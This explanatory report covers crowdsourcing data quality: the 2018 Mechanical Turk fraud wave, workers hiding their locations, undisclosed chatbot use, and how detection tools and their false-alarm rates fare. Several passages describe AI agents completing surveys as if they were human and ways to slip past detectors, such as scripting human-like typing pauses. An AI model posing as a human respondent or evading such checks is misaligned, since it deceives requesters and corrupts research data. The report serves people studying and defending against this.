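A wider spread of ratings is useful only if it reflects differences in the work, and some of it may come from careless clicking. When the platform shuffled the six answers, employers chose the first one 25.2 percent of the time, compared with the 16.7 percent expected if position made no difference. Ratings on the worded scales did not visibly inflate in 90 days, whereas average scores on a new numeric scale rose by about 0.3 stars in three months in 2007. But among employers who gave many ratings, scores on the worded scales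 rose gradually, possibly by as much as a full point after 100 ratings. It is unknown whether these scales would stay informative for years.

Better wording would help less on Mechanical Turk. It could let requesters rate quality separately from deciding whether to pay, whereas approval and rejection combine the two. But a requester who hasn't read the work can't rate its quality on any scale.

CloudResearch's lists avoid this problem by testing workers directly. The company draws survey questions from a large stock and tries not to show anyone the same material twice. It also looks for technical signs of trouble, such as a foreign connection in a study limited to Americans, or several attempts from one device. Dissatisfied researchers can bar a worker from their own future studies without rejecting the work, so the worker still gets paid, and the company looks for workers whom several researchers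 have barred.

Using these methods, the company blocked 39 percent of the workers it examined, while researchers rejected 0.5 percent of submissions. The two figures measure different things, since a blocked worker may have submitted plenty of acceptable work. Some of the 65,000 may be honest people who did badly on a few surveys. The average blocked worker passed three of the four attention checks, so a requester who relies on the list will turn away some people who would have done the job properly.

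## What did the 2018 fraud wave on Mechanical Turk show?

In the summer of 2018, academics who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk began receiving unusually many nonsensical answers. On 7 August one of them asked a Facebook group of researchers whether others had noticed a drop in quality, according to TurkPrime (2018), the company that later became CloudResearch. Similar reports soon came from around the world, and many of the bad answers seemed to come from the same few places.

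### Why researchers suspected bots

In *Data contamination on MTurk*, Ryan (2018) gave one of the most detailed early descriptions of the fraud. In July he and Yanna Krupnikov had collected 1,097 responses to a survey about a fictional politician named Mike Harper. Sixty-eight of the responses had the same map coordinates in Buffalo, New York. Of these 68 respondents, 47 gave their age as 30, and 46 of the 47 said they were male. When invited to comment on the survey, about two thirds of the 47 wrote only "good". Some accounts submitted identical text at the same moment.

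This looked like the work of bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically, but Ryan concluded that somebody was answering from several accounts with help from software. Some answers included details from the survey's four-minute video that nobody could have found online, so a person must have watched it. One respondent also mentioned that Harper had resigned, which was true only in a version of the study given to other people. Prolific's *Bots and data quality on crowdsourcing platforms* reached a conclusion similar to Ryan's and warned that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, might not help.

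### Workers who hid their location

Survey software can record a respondent's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and use it to estimate the respondent's location. In August 2018, Dennis, Goodson and Pearson identified a way to hide that location (*Online Worker Fraud and Evolving Threats to the Integrity of MTurk Data*, 2018). A worker anywhere in the world can rent a virtual private server, which is part of a computer in a server farm, and connect through it. The software then records the server farm's location, so everyone who rents there appears to be in the same place. An American at home usually has an address from a provider such as Verizon, but the suspicious addresses belonged to companies with names such as "Joe's Data Center", which were server farms, according to the University of Kentucky.

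Workers abroad had a reason to do this, because surveys restricted to Americans tended to pay better. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) point out in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* that Amazon's identity and tax checks did not stop them, because they could buy accounts from Americans or have relatives open them.

In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman tested whether these workers were human. They used their company's records to find 560 workers who had submitted more than 80 percent of their jobs from server farms, and over 140 of them took a new survey. All of them passed a CAPTCHA and left blank an invisible form, laid over a question, that a bot would have filled in. But 89 percent called a pictured eggplant a "brinjal", the Indian English word, while 95 percent of a comparison group called it an eggplant. Most of the server-farm group also failed a basic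 English test. Moss and Litman worked for CloudResearch, which sold tools for blocking server farms, but two independent teams also found little or no sign of bots.

Some workers did not hide their location, perhaps because they forgot. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, about 18 percent of these workers were in Venezuela and about 12 percent were in India, the two largest groups. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) linked the problem to Venezuela's collapsing economy. Workers who hid their location may have come from other countries.

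Workers with hidden or foreign locations produced much of the bad data, though not all of it. On 22 August 2018, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 576 workers who had at least 95 percent approval and 100 completed jobs. They checked whether workers' ages matched their birth years, whether they named a real town and recognised it later, and whether their two written answers made sense. Thirty-nine workers failed at least one check. About 25 of them were among the 96 workers using a virtual private server or a foreign IP address. The rest of the 96 passed every check.

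Respondents were answering from abroad or hiding their location years before the problem drew attention in 2018. Kennedy and colleagues looked up the IP addresses of 24,610 respondents from 37 of their own earlier studies. About 20 percent of respondents in the summer and autumn of 2018 were abroad or hiding their location, compared with more than 15 percent in April 2015.

### What each signal caught

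*The micro-task market for lemons*, by Ahler, Roush and Sood, is the fullest test of the warning signs. On 17 August 2018, they collected 2,000 responses to a ten-minute survey from workers with at least 95 percent approval, paying 60 cents per response. They ran two more surveys in 2020 and required 95 percent approval only in the second. In all three surveys, everyone who took the CAPTCHA passed it.

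| Signal | August 2018 | June 2020 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklisted address | 16.1% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Same address more than once | 5.3% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Foreign address | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Any suspicious or missing address | 20.3% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Two or more improbable answers | 6.3% | about 30% | about 21% |
| **Any of these** | **24.7%** | **37.9%** | **27.6%** |
| Responses | 2,000 | 1,505 | 409 |

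**Blacklisted addresses** are ones that security services have linked to spam, attacks or similar abuse. Many, but not all, belong to services that hide a user's location. Ahler and colleagues used IPVOID, a collection of blacklists. Kennedy and colleagues compared it with IP Hub, a service designed to detect hidden locations, and found that IPVOID also blocked some ordinary home connections. In their August survey, IPVOID flagged 104 respondents, 37 of whom IP Hub rated safe, and missed 29 whom IP Hub flagged. The totals are similar, so the 16 percent may be a fair estimate of how common the problem was, but IPVOID does not reliably identify which workers were cheating.

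Duplicate IP addresses can mean that one person is using several accounts, or that two people share a home. In most of Ahler and colleagues' cases, the responses began or ended within a minute of each other, so the researchers suspected that one person had submitted both. Repeated map coordinates are weaker evidence, because the software often gives everyone in a town the same coordinates. Checking for repeated coordinates would also have missed 23 percent of the workers whom Kennedy and colleagues caught using a virtual private server, and these workers' responses were just as bad as the others'.

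To find **improbable answers**, Ahler and colleagues asked respondents how long they slept and whether they were deaf, had impaired vision, had an artificial limb, or belonged to a gang or had a relative in one. They flagged anyone with two or more unusual answers. About 5 percent of respondents claimed an artificial limb in 2018, and about 20 percent did in July 2020. They call these respondents "trolls" who answer as a joke, and people who gave such answers were more likely to admit to joking in surveys. But a worker who clicks "yes" to everything without reading would give the same answers. The flag will also catch a few honest workers who have two of these traits.

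The improbable answers and the suspicious addresses mostly came from different people. In 2018, only 38 of the 406 respondents with a suspicious or missing address also gave two or more improbable answers.

Speed was a poor way to identify suspect respondents. The typical respondent took about nine and a half minutes in 2018, and just over 2 percent finished in under 245 seconds. These fast workers did not give worse data, so Ahler and colleagues left them out of the suspect group. The respondents they flagged took 166 seconds longer on average than the others. The server-farm workers in Moss and Litman's study took nearly twice as long as the comparison group, perhaps because they read English slowly or were doing several jobs at once.

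Experienced workers are often both fast and good. In July 2020, workers who reported more than 1,000 completed jobs took an average of 280 seconds, and Ahler and colleagues flagged 6.9 percent of them as suspect. Workers with fewer than 100 jobs took an average of 545 seconds, and half were suspect. A requester who removed the fastest responses could therefore have lost some of her best workers.

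The newcomers had passed the 95 percent approval filter because Amazon gave every worker with fewer than 100 completed jobs an approval rate of 100 percent. The filter therefore let in people with almost no record, as well as experienced workers whose ratings leniency had inflated. Experience seems to be a better filter, although workers reported their own job counts, and a careless worker could have reported any number.

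### How much bad responses weakened a result

Ahler and colleagues' June 2020 survey included an experiment on political bias. Respondents read that unemployment had fallen from 5.0 to 4.8 percent in 2016 and that inflation had fallen by a similar amount. Half read that this happened while Barack Obama was president and half while Republicans controlled Congress, both of which were true. People usually rate economic news more favourably when their own party gets the credit.

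Respondents without warning signs rated the fall in unemployment 12.5 points higher on a 100-point scale when their own party got the credit. Among the 579 suspicious respondents, the difference was 5.3 points. For inflation, the difference was 9.1 points among respondents without warning signs, and the suspicious group showed no detectable effect. Including the suspicious respondents reduced the measured effect by an average of 28 percent across the two questions.

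An effect that is 28 percent smaller takes almost twice as many respondents to detect with the same confidence, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size (1 ÷ 0.72² is about 1.9). Effects shrank less in two other experiments, by about 10 percent in one from the 2018 survey and by about 13 percent in one by Kennedy and colleagues, where the conclusion did not change. The June 2020 survey had no approval requirement and had more suspicious respondents than the others, so 28 percent is probably near the high end for researchers who used the standard filter.

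The same dilution can affect labels for AI. If careful workers prefer the first of two chatbot replies 70 percent of the time, and a quarter of all workers click at random, the recorded preference is 65 percent. But these studies measured survey answers, which a requester can't check against a known truth. In an ordinary labeling job, gold questions would have caught some of these workers, so the rate of bad labels in 2018 may have been lower than the rate of bad survey answers.

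### How the screens fared

Kennedy and colleagues built a screen that checked each worker's IP address with IP Hub before the survey began. In October 2018, 406 people tried to take the survey, and the screen blocked 67 who were using a virtual private server and 18 with foreign IP addresses. In 2019 Amazon began requiring official identification from American workers, shut down sites where people traded accounts, and monitored workers' devices and connections. The share of suspicious IP addresses in Ahler and colleagues' surveys fell by half between 2018 and July 2020.

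The share of suspect data did not fall, because improbable answers more than tripled. Identity and location checks can establish who owns an account or where that person is, but they don't give the person a reason to read the questions. Some workers may also have become better at hiding their location. In July 2020, 17 percent wrote the date with the day first, which is unusual in the United States. They could have been abroad with addresses that looked American, or immigrants who still wrote dates that way.

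By the end of 2020, the workers who remained could pass most of the standard tests. In *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Ryan (2020) used CloudResearch's tools to block suspicious addresses and known bad workers, then asked 300 respondents to write one sentence about the most important meal of the day. He judged 28 of them suspicious because they wrote something irrelevant (such as "Sunday, because it is a day of rest"), copied text, or commented with phrases such as "very nice".

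All 28 people had chosen "eggplant" over "brinjal" in a multiple-choice question, and 26 had passed the harder of two attention checks. They also rated a well-made campaign advertisement and a poor one almost the same, so they probably weren't paying much attention. Ryan picked them out by eye, and the group is small, but the plagiarised answers are hard to explain innocently. He expected cheats to learn his meal question too, and advised researchers to keep writing new ones. In a later note he reported very good results with the workers on CloudResearch's approved list.

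Gureckis (2021) noted in *Mechanical Turk* that complaints about quality had returned that year, and talk of bots returned too. In 2022 Webb and Tangney wrote that only 14 of their 529 respondents were "human beings". Cuskley and Sulik (2024) objected in *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers* that readers had taken this figure as a verdict on the whole platform, although Webb and Tangney had said it was not one.

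### What screening cost honest workers

Some Americans use location-hiding services for privacy, and others travel. Kennedy and colleagues therefore warned workers to turn these services off before starting, and screened people out before they had done any unpaid work. Nobody appealed, though one worker complained that she was an American citizen abroad, which the researchers couldn't verify. A stricter screen would have excluded six people whose connections were too slow for the check. They were let in provisionally and turned out to have ordinary home addresses in small Midwestern towns.

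Rejecting completed work because of the worker's IP address is riskier. When Ryan ran IP Hub on his finished survey, it flagged one of the 28 suspicious respondents and eight whose answers looked fine. His earlier blocking had probably removed the easy cases, but rejecting everyone IP Hub flagged would still have denied payment to eight apparently honest people to catch one suspicious respondent.

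### Other platforms and the end of Mechanical Turk

Ahler and colleagues also looked up addresses from surveys on two commercial panels, Dynata and Lucid, using data from other researchers.

| Platform | Year | Suspicious addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, two surveys | 2015 | 17.7% and 17.9% |
| Dynata, one survey | 2015 | 4.3% |
| Mechanical Turk, one survey | 2018 | 20.3% |
| Lucid, three surveys | 2019 | 0.6% to 2.2% |
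| Mechanical Turk, two surveys | 2020 | 9.8% and 12.1% |
| Lucid, one survey | 2020 | 1.5% |

Ahler and colleagues estimated that a response from an unsuspicious address cost about 7 to 10 cents per minute of survey on Mechanical Turk and about 10 cents on Lucid, so Mechanical Turk's lower price saved little or nothing. One likely reason for the difference in suspicious addresses is that a panel company knows its members, sees them take many surveys and loses customers if they cheat. But the comparison covers only addresses, since the panel surveys did not include the rare-trait questions, and Ahler and colleagues mention separate concerns about inattentive respondents on Lucid.

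Mechanical Turk closed on 30 September 2026 as planned. Amazon also removed the platform's workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two services through which AI developers could order labels and human reviews. CloudResearch's *Connect* (2026) reports that the company retired its screening tools for Mechanical Turk on the same day. The Next Web reported that Amazon's notice cited only an "assessment" of its services, so there is no evidence that fraud was the reason. An organiser at Turkopticon told TechRadar that some people were still doing the work full time (*AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*). Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject the last submissions, and under Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure rules, any work not reviewed by then counted as approved.

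## How common is undisclosed chatbot use, and can it be detected?

Undisclosed model use takes two forms. In one, a worker pastes a question into a chatbot and submits the reply as her own. In the other, a program called an agent reads the pages, chooses the answers and submits them without human input, as Westwood's program did in his survey experiment. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes pasting as currently the more common problem. Gordon works at Prolific, which sells tools for detecting both.

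Workers who paste in chatbot answers leave different traces from AI agents that complete the task themselves, so a study that counts one may miss the other. Several studies also count chatbot use that no rule prohibited, so not all of their figures are rates of cheating.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words. They ran the study around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The task is tedious for people but easy for ChatGPT. It came from a 2019 study, so the researchers already had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

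They trained a small language model as a classifier to estimate the probability that ChatGPT wrote a text. The human examples were 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 study. The ChatGPT examples were 320 summaries it wrote with the workers' instructions as its prompt. The classifier was right on 99 percent of new summaries, or 97 percent when its training data included no summary of the same abstract. GPTZero, a commercial detector, detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

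The 44 workers produced 46 usable summaries. The classifier gave 21 of them (46 percent) a probability of chatbot use above 50 percent, and 15 (33 percent) a probability above 98 percent. The well-known estimate of "33 to 46 percent" therefore comes from two cutoffs. Accounting for the uncertainty of such a small sample as well widens the plausible range to 20 to 61 percent.

Veselovsky and colleagues also recorded keystrokes and pasting, and later used these records to check the classifier at the stricter cutoff. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. The other 41 involved pasting, but many workers had pasted parts of the abstract. The researchers therefore measured the longest passage each summary shared with its abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, this passage was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so most of the pasted text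 must have come from elsewhere. The classifier attributed 10 of these 13 to ChatGPT.

The keystroke data support the view that many workers used ChatGPT, but they are a weak test of how often the classifier wrongly flags human-written summaries. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45 percent of such summaries would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the five.

### Requests and obstacles

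Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific that July. Two of the six researchers worked at Prolific. The team estimated that ChatGPT had generated 33 to 35 percent of the 161 summaries from workers who were given no instructions about chatbots. The classifier flagged 55 percent of the summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text, compared with 9 percent of the others.

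Three weeks later they randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task, each combining one of three instructions with one of three levels of difficulty in copying the abstract. The table shows the classifier's estimates of chatbot use.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about chatbots | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
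| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use ChatGPT; we are monitoring | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The polite request had no detectable effect on its own. An explicit ban combined with an obstacle cut chatbot use by about two fifths. Each version had only about 80 participants, so differences of a few percentage points between versions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then asked participants whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. The clearest signs of use came from 31 people who had either finished faster than anyone could plausibly read and type, or pasted text ending in the blank lines that ChatGPT's web page sometimes added. Only 11 of them admitted using AI. Surveys that rely on self-reports may therefore miss many users.

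Prevention also had drawbacks. Participants who received the explicit ban kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, perhaps because they became nervous about reusing its wording. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), the published version of the study, points out that disabling paste also removes some of the best evidence against workers who find another way to use a chatbot. Presenting the text as an image is now a poor obstacle because current chatbots can read images.

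CloudResearch's *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* describes an experiment that found much less use. The company gave the same open-ended questions to three groups on Connect, its panel of research participants. One group received no warning, one was told not to use AI, and one was told that the company would reject AI-written work. In the third group, 1 person in 100 used AI. CloudResearch checked for AI text with a commercial detector and its own screening tool, and acknowledged that neither was foolproof.

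CloudResearch sells access to this panel and did not publish rates for the other two groups, so the result is hard to assess. But it doesn't contradict the Prolific studies, because people have less reason to use ChatGPT to answer questions about their own opinions than to summarise a medical abstract.

### Paste records in 2025

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) used keystrokes instead of judging the text to detect chatbot use in three studies with 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. A script flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then checked whether each flagged person could have typed their final answer with the keystrokes recorded. About 9 percent could not have, even though the studies included measures to deter cheating.

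The flagged participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average flagged participant above about 93 percent of the rest. A requester who selects workers by score would therefore select many of the people she wants to exclude. The flagged participants also answered questionnaires less consistently and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant. In simulations, cheating at this rate shrank measured effects by 10 percent, and studies needed up to 30 percent more participants to make up for it.

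Keystrokes can show that a person didn't type an answer, but not who or what wrote it. Asher and colleagues called the 9 percent "AI-assisted" in a preprint, but in the journal version they allowed for other kinds of outsourcing, which could include help from a friend.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied a passage of the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84 percent), although both groups had approval rates above 98 percent. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related IP addresses, so organised groups may account for part of the gap.

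Of the people Xu and Malkin flagged, 67 percent answered a reading question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Asher and colleagues had found the opposite on their tests. Every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried got the reading question right, so they suspect that people used chatbots for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions. Nearly all the flagged people were on Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is partly between two platforms.

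When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk, 29 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Another 14 percent sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the script. On Prolific, there were no flags among 50 people who were asked not to use AI. There had been four without the request, so the difference could be chance.

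### Programs that take surveys alone

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study of AI agents, which Gordon and colleagues posted in April 2026. They used a Prolific tool that checks for signs that software is operating the browser. The tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies that supply survey participants, but around 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

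Prolific had earlier compared the tool with other methods. Five agents each took a survey 25 times, and the company recruited human participants from those with its highest approval ratings.

| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's tool | 100% | 0% |
| Visual illusions that confuse AI models | 100% | 29% |
| Automated risk score (reCAPTCHA) | 96% | 7% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
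| Questions people shouldn't be able to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Standard attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that test consistency | 30% | 15% |

Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the study's claims, because Prolific had not let outside researchers use the tool. He also noted the company's financial interest in the result. Both points are fair. The test's 125 agent surveys also came from only five programs, so they provide little evidence about whether the tool would catch a program designed to evade it. Honest people with unusual software, such as a screen reader, might also look more automated than Prolific's top-rated participants.

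Even the 16 percent flagged on Mechanical Turk may not have been chatbots. Gordon said the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots his team ran on the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. He thinks the flagged responses probably came from simple scripts of a kind that has existed for decades.

### How many flags are correct?

Prolific's tool raised no false alarms among 124 human participants, but that doesn't mean it never would. If it wrongly flags a share f of honest people, the chance that 124 of them all pass is

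(1 − f)¹²⁴

This chance is 5 percent when f is about 2.4 percent, so a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4 percent is compatible with the perfect score.

With a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent, the tool would wrongly flag about 115 of 4,800 honest participants. It flagged fewer than 48 of the 12 companies' participants, so its false-alarm rate there was probably no more than about 1 percent. Those flags could all have been mistakes, so if the tool misses few agents, their true share is somewhere between zero and just under 1 percent. On Mechanical Turk, a false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent would produce about 10 flags in 400 responses. The tool raised about 64, which is too many for mistakes at that rate to explain.

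The same arithmetic determines what a requester can conclude from a single flag. The table shows what share of flags are correct for a tool that catches every case of chatbot use.

| Actual chatbot use | 0.6% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 2.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of responses | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 50% | 30% |
| 9% | 94% | 91% | 80% |
| 33% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

If 10 of 1,000 responses come from a chatbot, a detection tool that catches all 10 and has a 1 percent false-alarm rate will also flag about 10 honest responses, so about half of its flags are wrong. When a third of the responses come from a chatbot, almost all of the same tool's flags are correct.

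Vendors of detection tools sometimes advertise precision, the share of flags that are correct. Prolific reports a precision of 98.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent for its other tool, which looks for pasted chatbot answers. Both figures can be true only if chatbots wrote roughly 30 percent or more of the test answers. If chatbots write 1 percent of answers in practice, at most 63 percent of the tool's flags can be correct.

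Repeated flags are better evidence of chatbot use than a single flag. Suppose an honest worker submits 20 jobs and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. She has an 18 percent chance of at least one flag, but only a 0.1 percent chance of three or more. These figures hold only if the false alarms are independent. A worker who always drafts her answers in a word processor and pastes them in may set off the tool every time.

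### What workers' own ChatGPT histories contain

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, avoided some of these problems by examining workers' ChatGPT conversations directly. They recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to share their ChatGPT histories and Prolific work records. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. For each conversation that took place during a job, a language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied an answer or contributed substantially to one.

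ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 submissions, or 1 percent, and the rate did not detectably rise over the three years. But 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once. The average worker had made about 1,700 submissions, so even someone who used a chatbot for one in a thousand would probably have used it at least once.

The 21 heaviest users of ChatGPT, 5 percent of the group, made 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate would have been 0.4 percent. In 40 percent of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT, so these workers seem to have consulted it about a particular question rather than the whole job.

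Requesters paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, almost the same share as for the rest. The researchers found 60 assisted submissions in which the worker had pasted in instructions that explicitly banned AI and the requester had decided whether to pay. Requesters approved all 60. A threat to reject AI-written work may discourage workers from using AI, as in CloudResearch's experiment, but few requesters seem to carry it out.

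The rate for Prolific as a whole could be higher than 1 percent, because about three quarters of the 408 workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the study had no access to those conversations. People who planned to cheat may also have been less willing to share their records, although those who refused used ChatGPT about as often as those who agreed. The rate could also be lower, because all 408 used ChatGPT every week, which many workers don't. In a check of 100 submissions, the language model's judgments matched human ones well but not perfectly.

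Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Of those they asked directly, 11 percent said they had used AI to help complete a study. The others answered through a list experiment, which hides individual answers. Some participants saw three harmless statements, others saw the same three plus "I have used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study", and everyone reported only how many statements were true. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who have used AI. That estimate was 14 percent, close to the 11 percent from direct questioning, so privacy made little difference to the answers.

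Both figures look too low. About 63 percent of the survey participants used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408 workers with donated histories, at least 43 percent of the whole sample had used it on a study. Some may have forgotten a single exchange from years ago or not thought of it as help. Self-reports also vary between surveys. Stanford's business school describes one in which about a third of participants said they had used AI on open-ended survey questions at least sometimes.

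### Why the rates do not form a trend

The studies counted different things, so the difference between a third in 2023 and 1 percent in 2026 is not good evidence that chatbot use fell.

| Data from | Work and platform | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 46 summaries, Mechanical Turk | Text that a classifier attributed to ChatGPT | 33% to 46% |
| July 2023 | 161 summaries, Prolific | The same | 33% to 35% |
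| May to July 2025 | 928 people in three studies with deterrents, Prolific | Answers the person could not have typed | 9% |
| July and August 2025 | Short survey, 50 people, Prolific | Repeated pasting or an admission | 8% |
| July and August 2025 | The same survey, 49 people, Mechanical Turk | The same | 84% |
| Posted April 2026 | About 4,800 survey responses, 12 companies | Signs of an agent | Under 1% |
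| Posted April 2026 | 400 survey responses, Mechanical Turk | The same | 16% |
| December 2022 to February 2026 | 712,930 submissions of all kinds, Prolific | Help from ChatGPT in the worker's own history | 1% |

The two 2023 studies used a task that ChatGPT does especially well, while the last row covers more than 127,000 studies, many of which would give a worker little reason to open a chatbot. The rates also depend on what is counted. In a study with several written questions, the rate per person is higher than the rate per question, and the share of people who have ever used a chatbot is higher still. Some studies discouraged chatbot use, while others gave no instructions about it. The April 2026 figures concern agents, so they can't show whether pasting became less common.

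Only Sehgal and colleagues followed the same workers with one method for several years, and they found no change. Two studies each used a single method to compare Mechanical Turk with other sources, and both found far more suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk, so the difference between platforms is also fairly well established.

A requester who wants to know how much chatbot use to expect should therefore look for a study of similar work. For summaries written at a fixed price, the 2023 experiments are probably more relevant than the 1 percent figure, even though the models have changed since.

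### Text classifiers and human readers

A text classifier needs no special software on the worker's computer, so a requester can run it on old data. The classifier trained for medical summaries did well because it had hundreds of examples of that exact task. General detectors have to handle short answers on any subject, from any model, often with some editing. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) reports tests of people and automatic detectors on survey answers and concludes that platforms cannot rely on the detectors.

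More recent detectors are good at catching careless users. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, generated AI answers to three real surveys and mixed them with human ones. Existing detectors easily identified answers from simple prompts, but did little better than chance when an agent answered a whole survey as one particular person. A method that combined several signs in each respondent's behaviour scored 0.14 higher than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

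Text classifiers can be especially likely to mistake the work of second-language writers for AI output. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors misclassified 61 percent of them as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Those detectors often flagged predictable wording as AI-generated, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a requester with workers in many countries would have to test that on answers she knows the workers wrote themselves.

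Human readers rely on similar clues. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 said they had noticed AI-written ones. Most of the 44 cited an AI-like style, and only nine said workers had volunteered that they used AI. Researchers who judge by style can't know how many AI-written answers they missed or how many honest workers they wrongly suspected.

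Xu and Malkin had two people rate every answer. The raters agreed fairly well, and paste records or an admission backed up 80 percent of their suspicions. Xu and Malkin attribute this success to how few workers were trying to hide their chatbot use. A worker who wants to hide it can ask the chatbot for a short, plain answer with a spelling mistake.

Some questions make chatbot answers easier to spot by reading. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. The others more often named a friend, a relative or a performer. Such a question will stop working once people learn about it, and a real admirer of Turing would look suspicious.

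### Keystroke records

Keystroke records don't depend on writing style, so a plainly worded chatbot answer is as easy to detect as a polished one. The records also give the requester specific evidence to show a worker who disputes a decision, such as a 60-word answer entered in a single paste.

The share of participants flagged depends on where the requester sets the limit. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once, but the full set of rules flagged 23 percent. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted. They offered this figure as an illustration, not as an estimate of chatbot use. People also copy or paste for innocent reasons, such as to look up an unfamiliar word, write in another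 program, or translate their own sentences.

Workers can avoid a paste record by reading the chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it out. This takes longer and may still be detectable, because people tend to pause and revise more when composing text than when copying it. Xu and Malkin examined keystroke timing and found nothing suspicious, but an agent could be programmed to type with human pauses.

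Recording keystrokes also intrudes on workers' privacy. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises researchers to record only how workers entered text, such as by typing or pasting, and never sensitive content. Researchers who follow this advice can still count pastes, but they will find it harder to check whether a worker could have typed a flagged answer.

Keystrokes and writing style don't help detect chatbot use when a worker answers by clicking, as in most labeling. Bounded answers, such as ratings, choices and exact values, appeared in 53 percent of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, but Prolific's tool for detecting pasted answers covers only open-ended questions. A worker who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better can click on its choice without writing or pasting anything into the form. The requester may see that the worker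 copied the replies or switched windows, but Xu and Malkin found that window switches produced many false alarms and missed many suspected users. The requester could instead compare the worker's choices with those of the chatbots the worker is likely to have used, as Zhang and colleagues did, though their method ranks some honest workers below cheats.

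## What happened inside the large labeling vendors?

A vendor can supervise its workers more closely than a requester on a crowd platform can. It can interview people before hiring them, pay a second worker to review each submission, and record workers' screens. But vendors rarely publish how much bad work these measures catch, so most of the public evidence comes from leaked documents, anonymous workers and short company statements. The two most detailed accounts cover Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024 and the contractors who worked on OpenAI's models in 2026.

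### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran a program called "Bulba Experts", for which it wanted specialists in various fields to help train Google's AI systems. The model was Gemini, according to Techmeme's *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on the program, using internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays the report's main claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

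| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Contributors submitted gibberish, wrong information and reasoning written by a chatbot | Internal documents |
| Supervisors should check entries with ZeroGPT, a detector of chatbot text | Internal documents |
| Staff should turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela | Internal documents |
| Many contributors lacked the advanced degrees the work called for | A former contributor |
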